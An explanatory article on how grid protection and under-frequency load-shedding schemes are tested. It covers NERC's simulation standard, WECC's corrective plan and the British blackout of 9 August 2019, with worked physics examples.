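# Testing automatic grid and industrial controllers for rare emergencies

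## What emergency controllers do and how they can be tested

Electricity grids and industrial plants contain automatic controllers that may go months or years without acting and then have to act within seconds, or much less. A protection relay measures current, voltage or frequency on one part of a grid and signals a circuit breaker to open when a reading crosses a set limit. Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS, which Britain and Europe call low frequency demand disconnection) cuts off blocks of customers when a grid runs short of generation, so that the rest keep their supply. Chemical plants and nuclear reactors have shutdown systems that stop the process when temperature or pressure leaves its safe range. Because the emergencies these devices are built for are rare, it is hard to find out beforehand whether they will work.

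Power engineers have faced this difficulty for as long as there have been grids. They have developed test methods and can check them against a record of real emergencies. Newer machines now present the same difficulty. Developers train some controllers from data instead of writing their rules by hand, and AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions through tools, with little step-by-step instruction) may come to act in emergencies that their testers never tried. The grid offers the best-documented experience, and understanding it takes a little physics.

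### Why frequency falls

The voltage and current on an alternating-current grid go through 50 cycles a second (50 hertz) in Europe and 60 in North America. The big spinning generators in steam, gas and hydro plants set this frequency, because they all turn in lockstep. Generation has to match load (electricity consumption) from moment to moment. When a power station fails, customers keep drawing the same power. The remaining generators make up the shortfall from the energy of their rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

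The speed of the fall follows from the energy in a spinning mass, which engineers call inertia when they talk about grids. That energy grows with the square of the speed, so a generator that gives up 1 percent of its energy loses only half a percent of its speed. Hence the 2 in the formula:

**RoCoF = (ΔP × f₀) / (2 × H)**

RoCoF is the rate of change of frequency just after the loss, in hertz per second. ΔP is the imbalance between load and generation, as a fraction of the capacity of the generators still running, and f₀ is the nominal frequency, 50 or 60 hertz. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which a generator could deliver its full rated power using only the energy stored in its rotation. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020), a guide from a US national laboratory, gives values of 2 to 7 seconds for typical power plants.

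In one worked example, a grid has 30 generators, each producing 1,000 megawatts (MW), and an inertia constant of 4 seconds. When one generator fails, the imbalance is 1,000 / 29,000, or 0.0345 of the remaining output, and the frequency starts to fall from 60 hertz at 0.0345 × 60 / 8, or about 0.26 hertz per second. Load shedding begins at 59.5 hertz in most of the United States, so this grid needs another 1,000 MW within about two seconds to avoid it.

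The formula describes only the start of the fall in frequency. Many motors draw less power as the frequency drops, and Denholm and colleagues estimate that this response of load adds about 0.4 seconds in their example. The size of the loss matters much more. The same grid has about one second after a loss of 2,000 MW and more than six seconds after a loss of 500 MW. Inertia is shrinking on many grids because solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines connect through inverters, software-controlled power electronics that do not inherently supply inertia. But inverters can raise a plant's output many times faster than a steam valve can, if they are set up to do so and the plant has power to spare.

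### Voltage and reactive power

Frequency is nearly the same across an interconnected grid, but voltage varies from place to place and depends largely on reactive power. Motors, transformers and power lines take in energy during one part of each cycle and return it during another. This exchange, called reactive power, does no net work, but equipment that supplies it raises the local voltage and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage.

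A heavily loaded line loses much of the reactive power sent along it. Reactive power therefore usually has to come from close to where the grid needs it, as FERC's *Principles for Efficient and Reliable Reactive Power Supply and Consumption* (2005), a staff report of the US energy regulator, explains. The report also separates static sources from dynamic ones. A capacitor, which is static, supplies a fixed amount at a given voltage and less when the voltage drops, which is when the grid needs more. Generators and some power-electronic devices are dynamic sources, which cost more but can change their reactive output quickly regardless of the voltage.

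A long transmission line both supplies and absorbs reactive power. The wires and the ground beneath them act as a capacitor, which supplies reactive power whenever the line is live. The magnetic field around the wires absorbs it, and absorbs more as the current grows. A heavily loaded line absorbs more than it supplies, so its voltage sags. When the load is light, the surplus raises the voltage. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from the UK Energy Research Centre, points out that this can happen on sunny days, when solar panels on local networks supply nearby customers and transmission lines carry little power. Operators then switch in shunt reactors, large coils that absorb the surplus.

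Load shedding, the standard response to falling frequency, cuts off customers. This also reduces the load on the lines, which can raise the voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the American research institute prepared for two Spanish power companies, warns that shedding sometimes makes an overvoltage worse. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, load shedding operated in both countries but could not stop the collapse. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes this failure to the fact that the blackout was an overvoltage event.

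### Layers of defence

In Britain's power outage of 9 August 2019, the layers of the grid's defences acted on timescales from milliseconds to minutes. Lightning struck a transmission line, and relays and circuit breakers cleared the fault in less than 80 milliseconds, according to the *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by Ofgem, the energy regulator. Two large power stations and many small generators still dropped out. Generators and batteries held in reserve then had to raise their output, the fastest group within 10 seconds and a second group within 30. About a minute after the lightning strike, after more generation was lost, the frequency fell below 48.8 hertz and the first stage of load shedding operated. The frequency rose back above that level within 200 milliseconds. Control-room staff called up further reserves and returned it to 50 hertz within five minutes of the fault.

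Relays act in milliseconds, load shedding in fractions of a second, reserves in seconds and operators in minutes. Engineers set load shedding to start only at a low frequency so that reserves can act first, even though they are slower. Britain's scheme has nine stages, each set to operate at a lower frequency than the one before, and the first is meant to drop 5 percent of load. Operators come last partly because their tools are slow. EPRI notes that the software that checks a grid's safety for them typically runs every 5 or 10 minutes, and a burst of rapid switching can change the grid faster than the software can check it.

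A rule called N-1 determines how much reserve a grid needs. A grid with N elements in service must stay within its limits after losing any one of them, whether a line, a generator or a cable to another country. Engineers call such a loss a contingency, and write N-k for the loss of k elements together. UKERC's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?* (2019) explains that many operators around the world follow this rule and hold enough fast reserve to cover the largest single source of power. Covering two losses at once would cost more, and Britain was already spending over £270 million a year on response and reserve. The commentary's author could recall only two near-simultaneous losses of large generation in Britain in 25 years.

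That is a reasonable trade-off, but it means that load shedding is meant for events beyond those operators have paid to withstand, and these are the events they have the least experience with.

### Dependability and security

A protective device can fail to act when it should, or act when it should not. Engineers call either one a misoperation. Dependability is the likelihood that the device acts when needed, and security is the likelihood that it stays quiet otherwise. (The word has nothing to do here with hackers.)

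Most ways of improving either dependability or security worsen the other. A relay on a sensitive setting will detect a fault that draws little current, such as a line touching dry ground, but it may also trip on the surge from ordinary switching or on a fault on another line. *Dependability Versus Security* (Pond, Lu and Mack, 2009) gives the extreme example of a common type of relay element that, when set to respond to half an ampere, reaches 1,000 miles or more on a line of 230 kilovolts and above. The paper also describes a cycle in which a relay misses a fault, engineers make it more sensitive, and some years later the line trips unnecessarily and they are tempted to undo the change.

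Setting the threshold for load shedding involves the same tradeoff. In the example grid of Denholm and colleagues, lowering the first stage from 59.5 to 59.3 hertz gives the reserves about 1.3 more seconds to work, so fewer customers lose power needlessly. If the reserves fail anyway, shedding starts later and at a lower frequency.

Adding a second relay reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose each relay has a 1 percent chance of missing a fault and a 1 percent chance of tripping falsely during a disturbance elsewhere, and that their errors are independent. If either relay can open the breaker, the chance of a missed fault falls to 0.01 percent, but the chance of a false trip rises to about 2 percent. If both must agree, the chance of a missed fault rises to about 2 percent and the chance of a false trip falls to 0.01 percent. A two-out-of-three vote lowers both to about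 0.03 percent but needs a third set of equipment.

The weak point in this arithmetic is the assumption that relays fail independently. *Line Protection* (Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues, 2010) says that when redundant relays fail together, the most common causes are wrong settings and design errors, which buying the second relay from another manufacturer does not prevent. It also cites a utility that traced the cause of every misoperation over 18 months. The utility found 79 misoperations in more than 1,400 relay operations, with about five false trips for every failure to trip. This ratio does not measure how much harm each kind of error does. On a healthy grid with spare lines, customers may not notice a false trip, while a fault that nobody clears can wreck equipment. But a false trip may disconnect a line that a grid already in trouble needs to avoid collapse.

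### Kinds of test

Engineers have five main ways to find out how a controller will behave. They differ in how much of the test is real.

| Test | Device | Grid or plant | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline dynamic simulation | Modelled | Modelled | Invented |
| Bench test | Real | Absent | A few injected signals |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Real | Modelled, in real time | Invented |
| Staged field test | Real | Real | Mild, on a chosen day |
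| Replay of a real event | Real or modelled | Recorded | Real, already past |

A dynamic simulation calculates how frequency, voltage and power flows change in the seconds after a disturbance. It is easy to repeat and can test conditions that no operator would impose on a real grid. For that reason, the North American design test for load shedding, which assumes a generation shortfall of up to 25 percent, is a simulation. The results can be no better than the models. Before August 2019, the operator of Hornsea 1, a wind farm off the Yorkshire coast, had simulated the farm with its equipment manufacturer. The simulations identified the right control system, showing poor voltage control at the full planned output of 1,200 MW, but badly understated how it could fail. Ofgem found that they gave no sign of problems at 799 MW, or that the farm could become unstable and drop its output even at full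 load. In August 2019, after a lightning strike, the farm became unstable and dropped its output while generating 799 MW.

In a bench test, a technician feeds currents and voltages into the actual device and checks that it trips at the right value and in the right time. This catches broken parts and mistyped settings. It reveals little about how the device and the grid affect each other, because the injected signals stay the same whatever the device does. It can also miss hidden failures, which are flaws that get through every test in the factory and at installation. Schweitzer and colleagues describe a likely example in some relays built before 1990, whose capacitors drifted in value over the years and could corrupt the relay's measurements. No test of a new relay would have shown this. In one of the 79 misoperations, a relay tripped wrongly for a fault on a parallel line, then worked perfectly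 when engineers tested it afterwards. The other 78 had causes that engineers could find, and in principle could have found earlier.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real relay to a computer that simulates the grid in real time, in steps of some tens of microseconds. When the relay signals a breaker to open, the simulated breaker opens, the simulated currents change, and the relay responds to the new conditions. On a sales page titled *Protection Hardware-in-the-Loop (HIL) Testing*, the relay maker SEL advertises more than 1,000 fault cases in under 24 hours and calls that the equivalent of many years of operating history. The equivalence is only partial, because years of service also bring ageing parts, careless maintenance and faults that nobody thought to include in the tests. The method also still relies on a model of the grid.

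A staged field test is the only method that puts real equipment on a real grid under a condition that engineers have created on purpose. It can expose whatever the models left out, but the operator has to be cautious, so it picks a quiet day, makes a small change and keeps a way to reverse it. Britain's grid operator has yet to run without any gas-fired power stations, and UKERC expects it to try this for short periods before making it routine. Such trials build confidence about normal running but reach only the mildest emergency conditions. Sometimes nobody runs a test. Ofgem found that the grid operator had relied heavily on the Hornsea 1 wind farm's own certificate that it met the rules for riding through faults.

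After a real emergency, engineers can replay the recordings through a relay, or run their model from the same starting point and see whether it reproduces what happened. No other test checks a model against a real emergency, and engineers learn something when the model fails. But the recordings are often poor. Ofgem could not fully establish the causes and timeline of the 2019 outage because local network companies held so little data on small generators. EPRI found no high-resolution measurements for many of the devices that tripped early on in Spain. Even a good replay covers only one event that began from one state of the grid.

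All these methods are difficult to apply because the emergencies that matter are rare, dangerous to create, and different each time. A load-shedding relay may go years without needing to act, and a clean record over those years supports a much weaker claim than it seems to, as the designers of reactor shutdown systems have worked out in detail. No operator will disconnect two large power stations on a working day to test the last line of defence. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) identifies the Iberian blackout as the first in continental Europe in which generators disconnected in a cascade as the voltage rose, so replaying every earlier blackout on that grid would not have included one like it.

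## The North American simulation test for load shedding

In the United States and much of Canada, planners test load shedding by simulating a grid that suddenly loses up to a quarter of its supply. The rules are in standard PRC-006, *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and FERC approves them for the United States. Version 5 took effect on 1 April 2021 and was still in force in June 2026, when the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC, 2026) was taking comments on how to bring in an amendment for the western grid. The draft amendment, in WECC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, does not change the test for the rest of the continent.

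Planning coordinators, the organisations that study a region's grid years ahead, design and simulate each load-shedding scheme. The utilities must then "arm" enough feeders, the local lines that supply customers. An armed feeder has a relay that disconnects it at a set frequency.

### Islands and imbalances

When the lines between two parts of a grid trip, each part may keep running on its own as an island. An area that imports a quarter of its power loses that quarter when it becomes an island, while a grid as large as the western one is unlikely to lose a quarter of its generation at once. Planners therefore simulate load shedding on islands.

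NERC requires planners to write down criteria for where the grid might split into islands, based on past events and system studies. They must then test the islands they identify with these criteria and any area that a protective scheme is designed to disconnect. Outside the West, they also test the whole region or interconnection as a single island.

After a disturbance in 2011 broke up the western grid in new ways, planners listed 14 possible islands. They later agreed that it would be adequate to simulate two, the northern and southern islands that an automatic scheme creates when major lines between them fail. WECC's *2024-2026 Underfrequency Load Shedding Program Assessment* (2026) keeps to these two and reports that the work group has found no other plausible island. Passing the test on these two islands is weak evidence that load shedding would work if the grid split elsewhere, because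 an island might then contain little load armed for shedding.

For each island, planners create a shortfall, which the standard defines as:

**imbalance = (load − generation) / load**

The scheme must work for any imbalance up to 25 percent. In WECC's heavy summer case, the northern island had 79,750 MW of load and 86,696 MW of generation. To reach the 25 percent limit, engineers removed 26,882 MW of generation, which left 59,814 MW and a shortfall of 19,936 MW. WECC also simulates imbalances of 10 and 20 percent. These smaller losses are useful tests because a scheme built for a large loss may shed too much load in a small one.

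### What counts as a pass

The simulated frequency must stay between two curves for 60 seconds, or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 hertz. The curves allow a deep dip at first but only shallower dips later.

| Time | Lower limit (Hz) | Upper limit (Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 seconds | 58.0 | 61.8 |
| 10 seconds | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| 30 seconds | 58.7 | 61.2 |
| After 60 seconds | 59.3 | 60.7 |

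Between 2 and 60 seconds the lower limit is 0.575 log₁₀(t) + 57.83, where t is the time in seconds. The upper limit guards against shedding too much load, which leaves an island with more generation than it can use.

Further limits protect generators and their transformers, whose iron cores saturate magnetically when the voltage is too high for the frequency. The limits apply to the voltage divided by the frequency, each expressed as a fraction of its normal value ("per unit"). If the voltage is 10 percent high and the frequency is 58 hertz, the ratio is 1.10 / 0.967, or about 1.14. During one simulated event, the ratio may exceed 1.18 for no more than 2 seconds in total, and 1.10 for no more than 45 seconds. These volts-per-hertz limits cover single generating units above 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly, megawatts) and plants above 75.

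Load shedding can raise the voltage. If a scheme requires it, the owners of transmission lines must also switch capacitors, reactors and lines automatically to limit the rise.

The simulation must also include the protection on large generators. A generator that trips on low frequency adds to the shortfall, so planners must model the trip settings of any large generator set to trip at a frequency above a third curve, which is 0.2 hertz below the lower limit. They must also model the settings of those that trip early on high frequency, and any automatic reconnection of customers during the simulated minute.

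Planners repeat the assessment at least every five years and update their database of relays and armed load every year. If an island forms and its frequency falls far enough to start load shedding, they must also assess within one year how the equipment and the scheme performed. If they find deficiencies, they must reassess the design within two years of the event.

When a design fails the test, planners must write a corrective action plan with a timetable, but the standard does not limit how long the repairs may take. The Canadian utility BC Hydro raised this in WECC's *Response to Comments*, and the drafting team replied that FERC had approved the open-ended timeline. The western rules do not require a plan at all. WECC's *Standard Authorization Request* (2025) attributes the omission to an oversight, and an amendment to correct it passed a vote in April 2026, according to WECC's *Final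 Ballot Results* (2026).

### A fall in frequency, worked by hand

Suppose an island at 60 hertz loses generation equal to 25 percent of its load. Its inertia constant is 4 seconds, measured here against the island's load rather than its generators' capacity. No generator raises its output (engineers call this "no governor response"), and customers' equipment draws the same power at any frequency. The formula for the rate of change of frequency gives:

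**(0.25 × 60) / (2 × 4) = 1.875 hertz per second**

The frequency reaches 59.3 hertz after 0.7 / 1.875 = 0.37 seconds. If nothing intervened, it would reach 58 hertz, the lowest value the test allows, after 1.07 seconds.

The next case adds two stages of load shedding, at 59.3 and 58.9 hertz, each of which disconnects 12.5 percent of the original load. A relay takes time to measure the frequency, and a breaker takes time to open. WECC's *UFLS PRC-006-5 D.B.3.1 Corrective Action Plan* (2025) gives the western limit for both together as 14 cycles, or 0.233 seconds. The sequence below uses that delay.

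| Time (s) | Event | Frequency (Hz) | Rate of fall afterwards (Hz/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Generation lost | 60.00 | 1.88 |
| 0.37 | First threshold crossed | 59.30 | 1.88 |
| 0.59 | Second threshold crossed | 58.90 | 1.88 |
| 0.61 | First stage disconnects | 58.86 | 0.94 |
| 0.82 | Second stage disconnects | 58.66 | 0 |

The frequency passes the second threshold before the first stage disconnects any customers. Both stages will therefore operate even when the first would have been enough, though here the island needs both. If the imbalance were only 12.5 percent, the frequency would fall half as fast and be at 59.08 hertz when the first stage disconnected customers, so the second would correctly stay idle.

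The frequency stops falling at 58.66 hertz, well above the floor, but this scheme still fails the test. Load and generation now match, so the frequency does not recover, and after about 28 seconds the lower limit rises above it. To pass, the island needs generators with spare power or more load to shed. It also needs to keep its inertia, because with an inertia constant of 2 seconds instead of 4, the same two stages would stop the fall at about 58.2 hertz.

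### Choosing the stages

Designers set the first threshold low enough that the largest expected loss will not trigger it, and they coordinate the thresholds with generators' protection, as NERC's *Recommended Approaches for UFLS Program Design with Increasing Penetrations of DERs* (2021) explains. (DERs, or distributed energy resources, are mostly small solar installations on local networks.) Within those limits, the schemes differ. Texas sheds 25 percent of load in three stages of 5, 10 and 10 percent. The main western plan sheds 31.1 percent in five stages of 5.3 to 6.7 percent each, between 59.1 and 58.3 hertz. The Western Power Pool's plan, which many northern utilities use, starts earlier, with five stages of 5.6 percent each between 59.3 and 58.6 hertz. Both western plans hold another 6 percent in reserve in case the frequency stalls at a low level.

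Small stages can match the size of a shortfall more closely, but thresholds that are close together give each stage less time to take effect before the next one starts. The Power Pool's first two thresholds are only 0.1 hertz apart. With a delay of 14 cycles, any fall in frequency faster than about 0.43 hertz per second will set off both stages.

### How the western scheme failed and then passed

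In late 2024 WECC's load-shedding work group reported that its scheme had failed in simulations of the northern island, where frequency fell below 58 hertz at 25 percent imbalance. The group looked back and found similar failures in its 2019 and 2021 assessments.

WECC drew up a three-phase corrective plan. Engineers would first improve the simulation. If the scheme still failed, northern utilities would add relays. As a last resort, WECC would raise the share of load that its plans require utilities to arm.

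Some relay times and substation loads in the simulation were wrong, and some generator models were old or missing. Other relays had dropped out of the simulation because the loads they were attached to had new identifiers. But in July 2025, after a round of corrections, the simulated frequency still dipped below 58 hertz, according to *Underfrequency Load Shedding Work Group Update* (Anderst, 2025), a presentation by the group's chair.

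The engineers then changed the simulated emergency. In several runs, they delayed the loss of some generators by up to 3 seconds instead of removing all the generation at once. With these delays and the better data, all 12 simulations met the frequency limits.

WECC argues that staggered losses are more realistic, because so much generation across several areas would not trip all at once. This is reasonable, since cascades often unfold over seconds or minutes. But in the example worked by hand, frequency falls to 58 hertz in about one second, so a delay of 2 or 3 seconds makes the emergency much milder. The engineers also set the delays partly by trial and error, repeating the process "until a successful simulation was found". A test adjusted in this way gives weaker evidence than one whose conditions the planners fixed in advance.

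WECC could not trace the failures to a specific cause in any one area, but its engineers found a possible contributor. Some motors in the model that had tripped on low voltage were reconnecting while the frequency was still low, which added load. When the engineers changed the reconnection timers as an experiment, the frequency stayed above the limit. For the final runs, they kept the original timer settings and staggered the generator losses. If real motors reconnect as the modelled ones do, a sudden loss of generation could still take the northern island below 58 hertz.

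WECC closed the corrective plan in February 2026 without starting the later phases, so it did not require any utility to install a relay. Anderst (2026), in *Under Frequency Load Shedding Work Group Update*, also set new rules for the next assessment. Engineers may stagger the losses by no more than 2 seconds, and at 25 percent imbalance the frequency must fall far enough to reach the last stage of each plan. The second rule prevents them from making the emergency too mild to test the whole scheme.

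The scheme did less well on voltage. In one southern run, the software counted 462 violations of the volts-per-hertz limits. Utilities checked the violations and excluded units that were offline, too small for the rule to cover, or affected by modelling errors. At most seven violations remained in any run, all in the area of one utility, PacifiCorp.

WECC attributes the high voltages to the combination of shed load and lost generators, and identifies a gap in its models. Only 10 of the 1,964 switchable capacitors and reactors in the southern island, and 249 of the 1,714 in the northern island, had a model that allowed them to respond during the simulation. The simulation could therefore barely test the automatic switching meant to control overvoltage.

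### Whether the load is there to shed

A relay can shed only the load its feeder is carrying at that moment. Northern utilities usually check their armed load against the winter peak, but WECC simulated a hot summer day and a spring day with light load. After the data corrections, the northern models had 27.2 percent of load armed in the summer case and 25.1 percent in the spring case. The two northern plans call for about 29.6 percent, assuming utilities split evenly between them. The southern island had 45 to 49 percent armed.

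In the summer run at 25 percent imbalance, the northern scheme's relays shed 16,715 MW, about two thirds of all the load armed for shedding, including the reserve for a stalled frequency. The shortfall was almost 20,000 MW, so other generators and changes in customers' load had to cover the difference. These figures all come from models, however, and in Britain on 9 August 2019 the relays shed less load than planned.

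Solar panels on armed feeders make the amount of load shed harder to predict. Suppose the customers on a feeder use 10 MW and their panels produce 6 MW. The feeder draws 4 MW from the grid, so disconnecting it relieves the grid by only that much. If the panels produce 12 MW, the feeder is exporting 2 MW, and disconnecting it makes the shortfall worse. A planner who counts all 10 MW as available to shed will overestimate the relief the scheme provides in both cases.

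NERC describes a study by ISO New England, the regional grid operator, which simulated an island with about 3,100 MW of larger solar and other distributed plants. The engineers varied the amount of small-scale generation on the feeders armed for load shedding from 2,100 to 4,000 MW. Load shedding disconnected all of this small-scale generation along with the feeders. The voltage then rose, and another 650 to 750 MW of the larger plants tripped. The frequency recovered more slowly when there was more generation on the feeders. In one comparison, the existing scheme failed the regional criteria, but a version that compensated for the lost solar generation passed.

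Older inverters can also trip before load shedding begins. NERC says it is generally believed that nearly all installations above 30 kilowatts built to a 2003 standard will disconnect once the frequency has been below 59.8 hertz for 0.16 seconds. In the hand-worked example, they would disconnect after 0.27 seconds, a tenth of a second before the frequency reached the first load-shedding threshold.

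NERC's non-binding guidance advises planners to model both large and small distributed generation, including its trip settings, and to study conditions other than peak load. Planners are still required to model trip settings only for large generators on the high-voltage grid, and the draft western amendment does not change that. In 2025 WECC wrote that the spread of inverters had made load-shedding assessments more important than expected. Its 2026 assessment includes a spring day with light load, as the guidance advises, but none of its recommendations deals with solar on armed feeders. In the West, at least, practice has changed less than the amount of solar seems to warrant.

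### Why planners accept a fixed ceiling

An island can lose more than 25 percent of its supply, but the standard does not require a scheme to handle a loss that large. WECC interprets the 25 percent figure as a guarantee that the grid can recover from a shortfall of that size under any loading condition. Too few real break-ups have occurred to estimate how likely each size of loss is, and a fixed figure makes that estimate unnecessary. It also gives the more than 30 planning coordinators who share the western scheme a common target.

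With a higher ceiling, utilities would have to arm more feeders, which would expose more customers to false trips. Québec makes a similar trade-off over frequency, according to the standard's rationale. It lets the frequency settle as low as 59.0 hertz because raising the threshold of its last-resort stage to 59.3 hertz would often cut customers off without making the grid more reliable.

Québec also does not use the 25 percent figure. No part of its grid could survive as an island when the frequency is low, so its planners simulate a list of extreme events on the whole grid. These include the loss of an entire power station, the loss of every line along one route, and a protection scheme that operates when it should not. The list bases the test on events that could happen on that grid, but it omits any that the planners did not think of. A fixed imbalance covers a loss of a given size whatever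 the cause, but it does not specify which generators fail or how quickly, and in the West the scheme passed only after engineers had changed the timing.

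## Britain, 9 August 2019: load shedding that delivered less than expected

On 9 August 2019, Britain's load shedding operated in a real emergency for the first time in eleven years. It disconnected about 1.15 million customers and the frequency recovered, but the grid got less than half the relief it should have from the disconnected load.

### From lightning strike to restoration

Just before 4.53 pm, the transmission grid was supplying about 29,000 MW. National Grid ESO, which operated the British grid at the time, held enough reserve to cover a loss of 1,000 MW, slightly more than the grid's largest single source of power. Lightning then struck a line north of London, and the grid lost roughly 1,500 MW within about a second. The table follows Ofgem's account, with timings from National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019).

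| Time after the strike | Event | Generation lost so far (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | Small generators (150 MW) and most of the Hornsea 1 wind farm (737 MW) drop out | 887 |
| About 1 second | A steam turbine trips at Little Barford, a gas-fired power station (244 MW) | 1,131 |
| Moments later | More small generators trip (at least 350 MW) | 1,481 |
| 25 seconds | Reserves stop the fall at 49.1 hertz | 1,481 |
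| From about 45 seconds | The frequency sags again from 49.2 hertz, as if the grid had lost another 100 MW | 1,581 |
| 57 seconds | A gas turbine trips at Little Barford (210 MW) | 1,791 |
| About 70 seconds | More small generators trip at 49 hertz (net 200 MW) | 1,991 |
| 76 seconds | Load shedding begins at 48.8 hertz | |
| 84 seconds | Staff shut down Little Barford's other gas turbine (187 MW) | |
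| Just under 5 minutes | The frequency returns to 50 hertz | |
| 45 minutes | The last customers get their supply back | |

Hornsea 1 dropped out because its voltage controller became unstable. At Little Barford, readings from three speed sensors on the steam turbine differed by more than the control system allowed, and the turbine stopped. Steam pressure then built up until the gas turbines had to stop too. Ofgem could not establish why the readings differed or why the pressure rose. Reserves due within 10 seconds delivered 17 percent less than contracted, and those due within 30 seconds delivered 14 percent less. Restoration went smoothly, although two network companies reconnected some customers before the operator told them to.

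### How protection settings enlarged the loss

Lightning had already tripped two other transmission circuits that afternoon without serious effect. This fault became serious partly because of the devices that protect small generators.

A generator on a local network must shut down if that network is cut off from the main grid, because it could otherwise keep lines live that repair crews believe are dead. It cannot detect the separation directly, so its "loss of mains" protection responds to indirect signs. One type trips the generator when the timing of the voltage wave jumps suddenly (a "vector shift"). Another trips it when the frequency changes too fast, which on many older units meant faster than 0.125 hertz per second. A fault elsewhere on an intact grid can produce both signs.

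The lightning strike set off the first type and removed 150 MW. The inertia formula shows how much those 150 MW mattered. National Grid ESO put the energy stored in the grid's rotating machines at about 220 gigawatt-seconds. With total energy in place of the inertia constant, the loss of Hornsea 1 and the steam turbine alone gives:

**(0.981 × 50) / (2 × 220) = 0.111 hertz per second**

This is below the 0.125 setting. Adding the 150 MW raises the rate to 0.129, just above the setting. Between 350 and 430 MW of small generators then tripped on the second type of protection, although they were still connected to the grid. Protection engineers call this kind of unnecessary trip a failure of security, and it happened at many sites at once.

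The trips at 49 hertz were less excusable, because since August 2010 the rules had allowed generators above 5 MW to stay connected down to 47 hertz. Ofgem suspects that some owners never changed their settings. It also heard that manufacturers may have built settings into some inverters that neither the owners nor the network companies knew about. *An Analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB Transmission System Frequency Incident* (2021), a University of Strathclyde study by MacIver, Bell and Nedd, reports that small generators had tripped in the same way in 2008, the previous time Britain shed load. National Grid ESO, however, wrote that nobody had previously observed protection operating at this frequency.

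Ofgem estimates that 1,300 to 1,500 MW of distributed generation disconnected over the whole event, possibly more than was lost from large power stations. An outage of this kind could also have happened without two large plants failing together. Ofgem identified a pair of circuits in Yorkshire whose loss that afternoon would have disconnected a group of power stations and small generators totalling at least 1,600 MW. The operator knew that faults could trip small generators, but it held reserve to cover this only in bad weather or when it judged the cost worthwhile.

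### Trains and pumps

The worst disruption came from equipment that grid planners do not test. Two classes of commuter train shut down automatically when the frequency fell below 49 hertz, although their overhead supply stayed live. Their technical specification required them to run for short periods at frequencies down to 48.5 hertz. The rail industry's standard gave a lower limit of 47 hertz but a normal operating range of 49 to 51 hertz, and the trains' settings seem to have followed the narrower range.

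Ofgem reported that 29 of these trains were stranded and that 22 stayed locked out until a technician arrived with a laptop. Drivers could no longer reset them after a recent software change. Rail companies cancelled 371 services, and the disruption lasted into Sunday, long after the grid had recovered.

Booster pumps at one water company did not switch automatically to their standby supply, which reduced water pressure for about 3,000 customers, according to the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by government, the regulator and industry. An oil refinery shut down safely when its protection detected the fall in frequency, but took several weeks to resume full operation. A simulation of load shedding could have passed every frequency limit without revealing any of these problems, because its models do not include the settings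 inside trains, pumps and refineries.

### Load disconnected and relief delivered

Ofgem found that the network companies disconnected 892 MW, about 4 percent of load, instead of the 5 percent set for the first stage. Some relays did not operate because the frequency fell only just below 48.8 hertz, and the rules allow a small measuring error. The 5 percent target also refers to demand at the winter peak, not on an August afternoon.

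The shortfall was larger on the transmission grid, where National Grid ESO estimated that load fell by only 350 MW, about 1.2 percent of the total. If both that estimate and the figure of 892 MW of disconnected load are right, about 550 MW of distributed generation was lost at the same time.

The recorded frequency is good evidence that the relief was small. Removing 892 MW of load should change the slope of the frequency by roughly 0.1 hertz per second according to the inertia formula, and removing 350 MW by only 0.04. MacIver and colleagues fitted a simulation to the measured frequency and estimated the relief at about 330 MW.

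It is less clear where the missing generation was. The natural explanation is that the relays disconnected generators along with the customers on the same feeders. MacIver and colleagues consider this likely. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee calls it the most likely cause in one chapter of its report, but in another it allows for "another unidentified mechanism" and warns of errors in the modelling. However, Ofgem describes the 892 MW as "net demand". If the companies measured the flow into each feeder, they had already subtracted the generation on it, and the missing 550 MW must have been somewhere else. Most companies kept only half-hourly records, which are too coarse to show what happened within a second.

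According to NESO's *System Operability Framework*, the operator had already found in a July 2017 analysis that load shedding could become less effective as distributed generation grew and inertia fell, and it invited experts to a working group in March 2018. (NESO, the National Energy System Operator, took over from National Grid ESO in 2024.) According to MacIver and colleagues, nobody had changed the scheme by August 2019.

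### Rebuilding the event in simulation

MacIver and colleagues divided the first 100 seconds of the event into 16 stages and reproduced them in a dynamic simulation that represents Britain as a single point with one frequency. They entered the well-documented losses directly. Where a loss's size or timing was uncertain, they tried different values until the simulated frequency matched the measurements. Their simulated frequency followed the recorded frequency more closely than National Grid ESO's published simulation had.

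A model with so many adjustable inputs can fit for the wrong reasons, but the researchers had one good check. They knew that the first gas turbine trip removed 210 MW and that the reserves had already acted by then, so the slope of the frequency depended mainly on inertia and on how much load falls as frequency falls. Their standard assumption, that load drops by 2.5 percent per hertz, fitted well, and the lower values they tried did not. The assumption matters because this effect reduced demand by about 540 MW in the first 10 seconds, and at 1 percent per hertz the reduction would have been only about 220 MW. Australia's grid operator has cut its own assumption from 3 percent to 1 percent.

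The researchers then changed one feature of the event at a time.

| Change to the event | Simulated result |
|---|---|
| Batteries deliver all their contracted reserve (62 MW more) | Load shedding starts later but still happens |
| Batteries and fast-acting power stations deliver in full (120 MW more) | Lowest frequency about 48.87 hertz, no shedding |
| All reserves deliver in full (about 260 MW more) | Frequency stays above 49 hertz |
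| No small generators trip on vector shift | Frequency stays above 49.5 hertz |
| No net loss at 49 hertz | Shedding very narrowly avoided |
| Shedding gives the full 931 MW of relief first reported | Frequency quickly returns above 49.5 hertz |

Removing the vector-shift trips helped most, because the frequency then fell too slowly to set off the other type of loss-of-mains protection. Changing the settings of 150 MW of small generators would have done more than 260 MW of extra reserve.

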